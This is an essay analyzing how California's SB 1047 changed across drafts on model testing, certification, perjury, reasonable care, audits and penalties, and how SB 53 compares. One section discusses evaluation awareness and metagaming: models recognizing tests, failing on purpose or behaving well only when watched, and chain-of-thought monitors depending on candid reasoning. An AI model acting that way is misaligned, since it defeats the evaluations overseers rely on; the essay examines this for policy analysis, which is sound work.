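In August the Legislature dropped the bill's requirement that developers name specific tests before training. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that testing can be iterative and that a developer might not be able to specify the tests in advance. The amended bill instead required developers to record the specific tests before deployment.

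The reason is sound, because testers learn what to try next by working with a model, and a test written a year before training ends may be obsolete by then. But the change also meant that developers no longer had to set passing results in advance. A company that has already spent $100 million and announced a release date has an incentive to accept a borderline score. Under the earlier texts, it would have had to explain why it was departing from its own published standard.

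The enrolled bill only partly made up for this. It required the protocol to state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them. A third party could then detect that a company had skipped a promised test, but a company could still follow a protocol that left the grading to its staff's judgment.

The enrolled bill required a developer's protocol to identify a testing procedure "which takes safeguards into account as appropriate". Whether it is appropriate to count a safeguard depends on whether it would still work when someone tried to cause harm. If a company runs a model on its own servers and filters every answer, it can reasonably test what a customer could get past the filter. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter and remove its refusals, so the tests would have to measure the model without those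 protections. Even a company that keeps its weights private would need some tests of this kind, because someone who stole them could run the model without the filter.

The enrolled bill's testing clause used the phrase "causing or enabling", while neighboring clauses used "materially enabling". The missing "materially" would have mattered only in an unusual case. Suppose one company's model gives attackers a complete plan and another company's model corrects the spelling. The attack is a critical harm because the first model materially enabled it. Read literally, the clause would have required the second company to test for the risk of such trivial help, although that help could never have made releasing its model unlawful. A court would probably have read "materially" into the clause.

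### The assessment before use or release

From June, the bill required developers to assess whether a model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm before using or releasing it. Read literally, the June wording created a minor problem, because testing a model requires using it. The enrolled text fixed this by exempting use exclusively for training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law.

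The enrolled text required an assessment for more of a company's own use of its models than the February text did. The February conditions on release applied before "commercial, public, or widespread use", which probably did not include a small team using a model to write the company's software. Under the enrolled text, the company had to finish the assessment before that team started using the model.

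The enrolled text also required a developer to record the specific tests and their results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing, and to keep that record for as long as the model was available plus five years. The developer did not have to publish the record but had to give auditors the materials they needed.

The assessment in the June amendments was only partly new. The February text already required developers to test the capabilities of every non-exempt model at the end of training and report the outcome in their yearly certification. The amendments required developers to finish the assessment before the model was used, and from August the bill also required them to keep a record of it.

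### What survived and what did not

| | February 7 | June 20 | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the tests | Exclude a hazardous capability | Show no unreasonable risk of critical harm | Evaluate the risk of critical harm |
| Fixed before training | Tests and passing results | Tests and passing results | A testing procedure |
| Safeguards | Outside the testing clause | Relevant, but not mentioned | Count "as appropriate" |
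| Margin for safety | Required | Dropped | None |
| Outside experts | Their modifications had to count | Dropped from the definition of danger | None |
| Later modifications | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Detail for replication | In the protocol | In the protocol | In the record of test results |
| Assessment before the company's own use | None | Required | Required, with a record |

The margin for safety was the most important requirement dropped from the later texts. A careful developer would probably have left a margin anyway, since a score just below the danger level still leaves some risk. But under the February text, it had to describe the margin in its protocol, where the Frontier Model Division could have questioned it. Under the later texts, a company could use the danger level itself as its limit without explaining why.

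The loss of outside experts matters because a company's own staff work for an employer that wants to release the model. They can fine-tune it and attach tools to it as competently as an outside firm can, and they often know it better. The enrolled bill brought in outsiders as auditors, but an auditor would have checked whether the company had complied with its duties, not tried to draw a dangerous ability out of the model.

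The June rewrite also removed two requirements that developers act on what others knew. Developers now only had to "consider" guidance instead of implementing it. The rewrite dropped the exemption and, with it, the rule against relying on tests with weaknesses that others had already identified. A court could still have held a company responsible for ignoring a known weakness, but the bill no longer guaranteed this.

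The switch to "critical harm" did not require any of these losses. The June text could have kept the outside experts and required a reasonable margin for safety below the level at which a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The change in what the tests had to show was much more closely tied to the new wording, because an event such as a mass poisoning has causes outside the model, including weak safeguards.

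### Testing one model under both texts

Suppose a company plans a model called Rowan that will be good at biology and programming. The company intends to sell access through its own servers and let customers fine-tune Rowan there.

Under the February text, the company starts by naming tests for the listed harms:

- Biologists write ten laboratory procedures, each with one serious mistake, and count how many mistakes Rowan finds. The company thinks Rowan's help would become dangerous at eight.
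- Rowan gets a terminal and a set of hacking tools, and tries to take over a replica of a power company's control network.
- Testers put Rowan in charge of a simulated payments business, tell it to steal, and leave it alone.

The fourth item on the bill's list, other threats of comparable severity, has no obvious test. A developer could ask specialists from several fields to spend a few weeks looking for dangers nobody had thought of.

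For a safety margin, the company decides that Rowan passes the biology test only if it finds five mistakes or fewer. After training, an outside firm fine-tunes Rowan to remove its refusals and runs all the tests. Rowan fails at hacking and theft but finds six mistakes in the biology test, one too many to pass.

Six is below the danger level of eight but above the passing result, so the company cannot make a positive safety determination, but it hasn't shown that Rowan has a hazardous capability either. It must keep its protections but can still release Rowan if its safeguards are adequate. It can test again later, for instance with real laboratory work and a comparison group using only public sources, and drop the protections if Rowan passes.

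Under the enrolled text, the company writes a protocol that names the areas it will test and describes how it will modify Rowan, but the protocol need not mention five or eight. The company can use the same three tests. Before its programmers start using Rowan for their own work, it must decide whether Rowan is reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. With a score of six and no required margin, it could conclude that Rowan is not. If the Attorney General later sued, a court would have to decide whether a careful company would have done more.

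The enrolled text also requires tests that the February clause did not mention. The company should hire people to try to get past Rowan's filters. It should test whether a customer could use the fine-tuning service to remove the refusals, because a customer's copy is a derivative. It should also ask Rowan to write training data that would remove its own refusals, and see whether the data work. The company has to record the prompts, tools, number of attempts and grading rules so that someone else could repeat the tests.

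The two texts differ most if the company wants to publish Rowan's weights. Safeguards would offer little protection once the weights were public, so under the February text the company would in practice need to lower the score to five or less, or find better evidence that Rowan is harmless. Under the enrolled text, it could publish the weights with a score of six if it reasonably judged the remaining risk acceptable.

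### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced a similar borderline case with a real model in May 2025. Its policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for a model that passed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them, but the company had started preparing because it expected its next models to come closer to the threshold.

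With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not confirm this either. It released the model with the stricter protections anyway, which *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes as using "a higher standard than we are sure is needed". The protections were designed to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic said it would keep testing and might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

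This closely resembles the February bill, which kept the protections in place until tests supported a positive safety determination. The enrolled bill had no equivalent way to lift the protections, although a company could have relaxed a particular safeguard if new results showed it was unnecessary.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) then argued that the safeguards met the company's standard. The public version omits some proprietary information and details that could help attackers, so outsiders can follow the argument but can't check all of the evidence. SB 1047 would have allowed similar redactions in the published protocol but given the Attorney General access to the full text on request.

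Anthropic also ruled out the need for protections beyond level 3. Two months earlier, it had added a higher threshold to its policy, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop such weapons. The release of Opus 4 therefore relied on safeguards against less sophisticated attackers and on the model's lack of this more advanced ability. The February bill's definition did not allow for this difference, because a model either had a hazardous capability or did not. The enrolled bill's judgment of risk could have taken both the safeguards and the missing ability into account.

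### Capability and safeguards in 2026

By 2026, developers were releasing models that they described as having dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reported that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

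The argument for releasing a model like this has to rest on safeguards. Under the February text, Astra would very probably have had a hazardous capability, since attacks of that kind could do $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure and would be much harder without such a model. Its developer could not have obtained an exemption but could still have released it by relying on safeguards. The enrolled bill would have had much the same result.

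In other areas, system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, still argue from what a model cannot do. Refusals complicate this because a model that refuses to answer may or may not know the answer. The LessWrong review *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's solution in its biology tests, which is to identify refusals and count them as successes. This gives an upper bound on what the model can do.

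If a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 15, OpenAI's method gives it a score of 70, counting the refusals as correct. If the danger level is 80, the company has a good argument that the model falls short on that test. If the danger level is 60, the test can't show whether the model reaches it, since the model might have known all 15 answers or none of them. The method also makes it hard to compare scores over time. The review suggested that the few large jumps in Astra's scores were probably artifacts of the adjustment.

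Counting refusals as successes adds a safety margin, and it shows that a developer may adopt one without being legally required to. Under the February text, outside experts would have removed the model's refusals and then run the test. That gives a direct result for the 15 questions, but it takes more work and creates a dangerous version of the model that the company has to keep secure.

### When a model recognizes a test

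Even a long series of failures cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a model to complete a harmful task, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1 in 100, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. If the rate were half that, an attacker who tried 10,000 times would still succeed about 50 times. To claim absence, testers need to run as many tests as attackers might make attempts, plus a margin.

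The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. That assumption has become harder to defend because some models show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In the revised section, OpenAI warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to consider the findings on evaluation awareness alongside the results.

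At the same time, OpenAI updated the card's section on "verbalized metagaming". The term describes a model that reasons in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such a model may do what it expects the grader to want, even if it would act differently outside the test.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, affects SB 1047's two standards differently. Under the February text, testers needed to know what a model could do. They could tell it to steal from a simulated business and see whether it succeeded. A model might fail on purpose, but testers could make this harder by fine-tuning it on the task. The enrolled text banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model *will* cause a critical harm. For a model that acts on its own, this risk depends partly on what it does when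 nobody has told it to steal. If it behaves well because it recognizes a test, the result is misleading. This made the enrolled standard harder to test, though it was closer to what the public needs to know.

A model's ability to recognize tests can also weaken the evidence for some safeguards. A filter that runs separately from the model works the same way whether or not the model recognizes a test, so attacks on the filter remain good evidence. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning depends on that reasoning being candid, and a model may refuse more reliably in tests than in use. A developer would therefore have a stronger case if it relied mainly on protections that do not depend on the model's cooperation, such as filters, customer checks and secure storage of the weights.

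### Capability thresholds return in SB 53

In July 2025, a year after removing "hazardous capability" from SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection decided that SB 53, Senator Wiener's narrower successor bill, focused too little on capabilities. The bill required large developers to describe their tests and mitigations, but the committee thought this might not be enough to show what the models could do. Wiener therefore agreed to add capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer decides that a model needs stronger protections.

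The committee relied on examples from industry. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, which Google had set below its critical level. At the critical level, a model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o3 and o4-mini models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Both companies left a safety margin by giving warning before a model reached the danger level.

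The committee also argued that outside experts could test a model against the same thresholds and check the developer's account. This is a good argument for naming the passing results in advance, as the February and June texts of SB 1047 required. Otherwise, an expert can repeat a test but has no agreed way to decide whether the model passed.

Under the July amendments, a developer had to publish its thresholds, how it would assess them and what it would do if a model reached each one. It had to disclose with each new model whether the model had reached a threshold, and report to the Attorney General when a model did so for the first time. The committee also changed which models a developer could leave out of its protocol, from those that "do not pose" material catastrophic risks to those "incapable of posing" them. The committee's June 2024 amendments to SB 1047 had mostly moved in the other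 direction, from ability to risk.

The Legislature narrowed these duties before it passed the bill. Its September version had simpler disclosure requirements, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as Newsom signed it, applies these requirements to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches:

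- defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying mitigations based on the results;
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The enacted law no longer requires a report when a model first reaches a threshold, and it has no provision on leaving models out of the framework.

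SB 53 does not set the thresholds or prohibit a developer from releasing a model that reaches one. The developer must comply with its own framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

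## What developers had to certify, and how sure they had to be

SB 1047 required developers to send the state signed, written conclusions about their models. In the spring of 2024 the Legislature put all of these documents under penalty of perjury, and in August it removed that penalty. Over the same months it twice changed how sure a developer had to be that its model was safe.

### Three certificates in February

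The California Legislature's February text provided for three certificates, all addressed to the Frontier Model Division:

- Before training, a developer that had made a positive safety determination certified the basis for it "under penalty of perjury".
- After training, a developer whose tests supported such a determination certified its basis, the test methods and the results.
- Every year, a developer whose model had no determination certified that it was complying with the bill. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign.

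No model would have needed all three, because a determination made before training removed the need for the other two.

Perjury, a felony in California, means swearing to something important that the signer knows to be false. The February text applied it only to the certificate that was hardest to get right, a forecast about a model that did not yet exist. A developer that lied about the results of finished tests did not face a perjury charge under the bill, although that lie would have been much easier to prove. The text also specified which officer had to sign the yearly certificate but not who had to sign the sworn one.

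Each year, developers had to give the state a certificate that described the "nature and magnitude of hazardous capabilities" their model possessed or might reasonably possess, and reported the test results. The certificate also had to assess the risk that the developer's safety and security protocol would fail to prevent harm even if everyone followed it.

### Perjury on every certificate

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis of the March 20 version, mentions perjury only for the determination made before training. The staff suggested that Senator Wiener "harmonize the certification process" with the rule for that determination.

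By April 16, the California Legislature had extended the perjury clause to cover all three certificates. It made the change in either the April 8 or the April 16 version of the bill, probably the April 8 one, because that was the first version after the committee's hearing.

Opponents called the certification requirements "unaccountably broad and hopelessly unworkable" when only one of them carried the threat of perjury. Extending that threat to more certifications did not broaden the duties, but it increased the legal risk for the officers who signed. The threat also made more sense for reports of tests that the company had actually run.

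The California Legislature's June 5 text also widened the requirement to submit a certificate after testing. Developers had to submit it once they had determined "if" the exemption applied, so, read literally, the requirement to send in methods and results also covered developers whose models had failed the tests.

### From what a model possesses to what it may cause

The June 20 rewrite removed the exemption and the certificates used to claim it. The marked-up text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) keeps the yearly certificate and adds another, due within 30 days of a model's first release. Developers had to make both certifications under penalty of perjury.

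The subject of the yearly certificate also changed with the new term. A developer now had to describe the critical harms that the model or its derivatives "may reasonably cause or enable".

Cedar, the invented model, could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but nobody had beaten its safeguards. Under the earlier wording, its developer had to report that ability whether or not anyone could get past the safeguards to use it. Under the June wording, the developer could have argued that Cedar, with its safeguards in place, might not reasonably enable any critical harm. The state might then have learned less about the ability.

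The drafters limited this effect by requiring the certificate to include the result of the pre-release assessment of whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing a critical harm. This made Cedar's ability hard to leave out, though the June text left some room to do so because it lacked the word "enabling."

The June amendments also required the signing officer to explain how they had checked the company's compliance. The certificate had to list the materials the officer had reviewed and the testing it was based on, and give contact details for any outsiders the company had relied on. The list of materials would have made it harder for an officer to claim ignorance of a worrying test report they had read, and would have shown if they had read nothing.

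### A statement without the perjury clause

The enrolled bill replaced the certificate with a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General. The same senior officer signed it and the contents were nearly the same, but the perjury clause was gone. The digest no longer described the bill as expanding the crime of perjury.

The perjury clause was still in the bill in June. Tech Policy Press lists its removal among the August 15 amendments, so the Legislature dropped it in the August 19 version, which made those amendments. The bill had both the critical-harm wording and this clause for about two months, so the new definition did not require removing it.

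According to Tech Policy Press, the amendments replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil penalties. The enrolled text supports the claim that criminal penalties were removed better than the claim that civil ones replaced them. Its main civil penalty applied only to a violation that caused harm or created an imminent threat. A separate clause barred false or misleading statements about a company's protocol, but only if they already broke another state law. If an officer had signed a false statement that hurt nobody, the company could have faced a court order, but the bill set no penalty for the false statement.

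The practical loss was probably small, since prosecutors would have had to prove that an officer knew the statement was false. But unlike a civil penalty, the clause threatened the person who signed. A chief technology officer is unlikely to treat the risk of prison as a business cost, the way a company can treat a fine.

Without the clause, employees became more important as a check on what the company signed. The enrolled bill barred developers from preventing or punishing reports to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner by employees with reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules. It also required an anonymous internal channel for reports, including reports of false statements about the protocol. The company had to give an employee who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors who were not implicated.

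### Three levels of confidence

The bill used three standards for how sure a developer had to be. One set of facts shows how they differ.

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Hazel and hires twelve biologists to find out whether it could help an amateur make a weapon that causes mass casualties. They remove Hazel's refusals and work with it for two months, but never get that kind of help from it. Ten conclude that Hazel lacks the ability. The other two suspect that it would succeed if connected to a good database of laboratory methods, which the team did not have. The company weighs their views and puts the chance that Hazel has the ability at 3 percent. It plans to run Hazel on its own servers behind filters, and estimates that a determined attacker would have a 1 in 10 chance of getting past them.

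**"Reasonably exclude the possibility"** was the standard for the exemption until June. "Reasonably" allowed a developer to disregard far-fetched possibilities. The doubt about Hazel is not far-fetched, because two specialists have named a specific way the model might prove dangerous, and the company could test for it. The developer also had to allow for later modifications, including connecting the model to new data. Hazel would almost certainly not qualify, so the company would have to keep all its protections.

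**Reasonable assurance** was the lower standard that applied from June 5. The bill specified only that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", so developers knew they did not have to be that sure, but not the minimum confidence they needed. A company that was 97 percent confident could argue that it met the standard, and the Attorney General could answer that a 3 percent chance of giving amateurs a weapon of mass destruction was too high to provide reasonable assurance.

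If the company also took its filters into account, as the June 20 text allowed, the chance that Hazel is dangerous and an attacker gets past the filters would be 0.03 × 0.1, or 3 in 1,000, provided the two are independent. The company would need reasonable assurance that the remaining risk was not unreasonable, so it could rely on a much smaller number than before.

From August, the central question was whether the company had taken reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, which depends on what a careful company would have done in the same position. A careful company would obtain the database and test Hazel again, since that would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent. If the company does so and Hazel still fails, it has strong evidence that it took care. If it skips the test to keep its launch date, it has probably failed to take care, even if Hazel later proves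 harmless.

The difference between reasonable assurance and reasonable care is greatest when testing is unreliable. A company might run every test a careful developer would run and still get ambiguous results, because nobody yet knows how to measure the ability well. It may then have taken reasonable care without reaching reasonable assurance. Under the June text, it would not have had an adequate protocol and could not have started training, while under the August text it might have had one.

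The ban on release stayed stricter. The enrolled text barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with no exception for a developer that had been careful. A court would probably have considered what the developer knew or should have known, because negligence law judges whether a risk is reasonable in the same way. But the Attorney General could have used the wording to argue otherwise.

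### Where reasonable care came from

California companies already owed a duty of care to people they might injure. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The August standard therefore added less to a developer's existing duties than the two earlier standards would have. The bill's main additions were requirements to publish a plan and undergo an audit, and a state official's power to sue.

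The enrolled bill listed four things for a court to consider when it judged a developer's care:

- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

None of the four was conclusive. A developer with a better protocol than its rivals could still lose if all of them were careless.

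These considerations go back to February, when the bill as introduced required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people "injured by a hazardous capability" and listed five factors that closely match the four above. Judging developers by the quality of their conduct was therefore part of the bill from the start, though it applied to private lawsuits. The August amendments made it central to the bill.

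In April, the committee's staff had noted that the "reasonable" standard is common in tort law, but its use in so many of the bill's definitions raised doubts about how they would be interpreted. Replacing the less familiar "reasonable assurance" with a standard that courts apply every day partly met that concern.

### Separate changes on separate dates

The Legislature changed the definition of danger once and the required confidence twice, and never both in the same version.

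| Version | Danger | Required confidence | Perjury |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Hazardous capability | Reasonably exclude the possibility | Certificate before training only |
| April 16 | Hazardous capability | Reasonably exclude the possibility | All three certificates |
| June 5 | Hazardous capability | Reasonable assurance | All three certificates |
| June 20 | Critical harm | Reasonable assurance | Both remaining certificates |
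| Enrolled | Critical harm | Reasonable care | None |

The table gives the standard for the exemption and the tests. For the protocol, even the February text required only "reasonable assurance" that the developer would avoid hazardous capabilities or contain them. The June 5 amendment therefore extended a phrase already in the bill and defined it for the first time.

The bill never paired hazardous capability with reasonable care, though the combination would have worked. If the Legislature had required a developer to "take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model with a hazardous capability", Hazel's maker would have had the same reason to run the extra test.

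The new definition made the last step, adopting a reasonable care standard, more natural. A negligence case normally has an injury, a cause and a careless act. "Critical harm" describes the injury and the cause, and reasonable care added a test for the careless act. A duty of care about a capability would also have been enforceable, but it would have looked more like a safety regulation than a lawsuit over an accident.

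### Who checks the checker

In the February text, outside audits were optional. A developer had to make sure that its staff followed the protocol, partly by "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate", but it could decide when third-party audits were appropriate.

The Future of Life Institute objected that "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework". It proposed either letting the Frontier Model Division audit developers or requiring audits by outsiders the Division had certified. The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that independent audits might be critical because the work would take so much expertise. But the April 16 version of the bill described the Division's program for accrediting auditors as "optional".

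The June 20 amendments made audits mandatory. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. It would also have had to attach an auditor's certificate to its own yearly certificate.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its analysis that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". That claim would have been harder to defend from 2028, when developers would have needed approval from a state-accredited auditor to release a covered model. The auditor would have had to certify compliance with a section that also banned the release of unreasonably risky models, so a private firm could have blocked a release by refusing to sign.

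The enrolled bill removed this power and moved the audits to an earlier date. From January 1, 2026, a developer had to hire an independent auditor every year but did not need the auditor's approval to release a model. The auditor's report had to identify any violations and assess the developer's steps to comply and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full report on request.

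The Government Operations Agency was to issue rules for the audits, but the section the bill cited for those rules set a deadline of January 1, 2027. For the first year, auditors might have had only their profession's best practices to follow.

No version of the bill that used "hazardous capability" required an outside audit, but that definition would have given an auditor something fairly concrete to check. An auditor could have repeated Hazel's tests, compared the scores with the passing results in the protocol, and reported whether the results supported the company's claim.

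The June text kept the named tests but added a broader judgment about risk. To certify compliance, Hazel's auditor would have had to assess the filters, the customers and the chance of theft as well as the model. Two competent auditors could have disagreed about whether a 3 in 1,000 chance was reasonable, even if they accepted every number used to calculate it.

Under the enrolled text, the auditor would mostly have checked the company's process. Documents and interviews would show whether the company had followed up on the two biologists' doubts, who had decided to release Hazel, and whether the safety staff could have stopped them. This evidence is less useful for judging whether Hazel is dangerous, but it is the right evidence for a standard based on care.

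Auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly also risked fines of up to $50,000 or $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. One clause singled out auditors who violated paragraph (6), which concerned the developer's duty to publish the report, but the drafters almost certainly meant paragraph (7), which barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation.

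### Penalties before and after harm

The February text capped fines at 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. From June 5, the bill based the caps only on the cost of the computing power used in training, at average cloud prices. For a model that took $150 million of computing power to train and $50 million of data and equipment, the cap fell from $20 million to $15 million for a first violation and from $60 million to $45 million for a later one.

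The more important change was to when the state could act against a developer. Under the February version, the Attorney General could seek the fine for any violation, even if nobody had been harmed, so a developer that had trained Hazel without a protocol could have been fined. But a court could grant an injunction or order the company to delete the model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

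The enrolled bill limited the fine to violations that killed or injured someone, damaged or took property, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". It removed that condition from injunctions. If a developer had no protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it to write one, but could not have fined it unless harm had followed or was imminent.

The Attorney General also gained discretion over whether to sue. Under the February text, the Attorney General "shall" sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law, but by April 16 this had become "may" sue after finding a violation. The June 5 text applied fines and model-deletion orders only to violations from 2026 onward, giving companies time to adjust.

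A definition based on harm suits enforcement after an attack. A court can then ask whether the attack caused mass casualties and whether the model materially enabled it. Investigators will have evidence of the deaths and damage, and perhaps the attackers' conversations with the model. Before an attack, a court applying the same definition has only a prediction to judge, and the two sides' experts can disagree about the odds for months.

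A hazardous capability exists before anyone uses it, so regulators could in principle prove it with tests and act early. That made the February definition better suited than "critical harm" to fines imposed before any harm occurred, although it depended on the tests being good enough.

The term "critical harm" never fully matched the rules on fines. The June 20 text used the term but still allowed fines before any harm occurred. In the enrolled bill, the harm needed to trigger a fine was much smaller than a critical harm. If a developer left Hazel's weights unprotected and a gang used a stolen copy to rob one family of its savings, the developer could have been fined because its violation caused a theft, even though the loss was far below $500 million.

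The fine was also small compared with the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. Hazel's $15 million fine would be 3 percent of the $500 million at which property damage began to count as a critical harm. The Attorney General could also recover damages, which could be far larger, but only as much as the company could pay. This is the main weakness of relying on enforcement after harm. A company worth less than $10 billion would lose no more from $100 billion in damage than from $10 billion, so the threat of paying does not make it more careful about the larger disaster.

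### Anthropic's letter and the August 15 amendments

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support SB 1047 if the Legislature amended it. The bill had used the term "critical harm" for a month by then, and the company's main objections were to other provisions.

Anthropic mainly asked that the state not enforce particular precautions before any harm had occurred. It argued that developers were still learning which precautions worked, so a state agency might lock in the wrong ones. It wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and to treat the quality of a company's safety protocol as one factor in whether it had taken reasonable care. It also asked the Legislature to cut the Frontier Model Division, cloud companies' duties to check their customers, and the rules requiring published prices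 from the bill.

The argument is persuasive for tests of dangerous abilities, where the methods were new and changing quickly, but weaker for basic protections such as guarding the model's weights, because companies already knew a good deal about protecting valuable data. It also does not solve the problem of a company that could not pay for the damage.

The committee passed the bill on August 15 with amendments that followed much of the letter. Tech Policy Press lists five major changes:

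- the end of criminal penalties for perjury;
- the removal of the Frontier Model Division;
- narrower enforcement before harm, through limits on the Attorney General's power to seek civil penalties;
- "reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance";
- a higher threshold to protect startups that fine-tune open models.

Wiener did not accept every proposed change. The enrolled bill no longer required cloud companies to publish prices, but they still had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also kept the Board of Frontier Models, which the Assembly committee had proposed in June to supervise the Division. The Legislature enlarged the board from five members to nine and gave it the power to approve changes to the computing thresholds. The board would not have received developers' statements or had any role in suing them.

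Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the amendments as window dressing, but they ended the threat of prison for false certificates and most fines before harm occurred. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill the day after the committee's vote. OpenAI opposed it the following week, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. The amendments did not address OpenAI's objection or those of critics who disliked any rule aimed at models instead of their uses.

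Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom on August 21 that the bill was much improved and that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. A few days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been subject to the bill, also backed it and called the decision a tough one. In exchange for this wider backing, supporters accepted a bill that would punish a careless company later than the version they had introduced.

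### What large developers attest under SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies on publication instead of sworn certificates. A large developer must publish its safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and review the framework at least once a year.

The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law does not require an officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and it does not mention perjury.

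The law does not require outside audits. An earlier draft would have required them annually from 2030, but the Legislature removed that provision before passing the bill. Large developers must instead describe how they use outside evaluators, so a company that uses few of them must disclose that.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for every incident.

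Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A large developer can incur one, even if nobody is hurt, by failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. For a company like Hazel's maker, the maximum for a single violation is one-fifteenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed.
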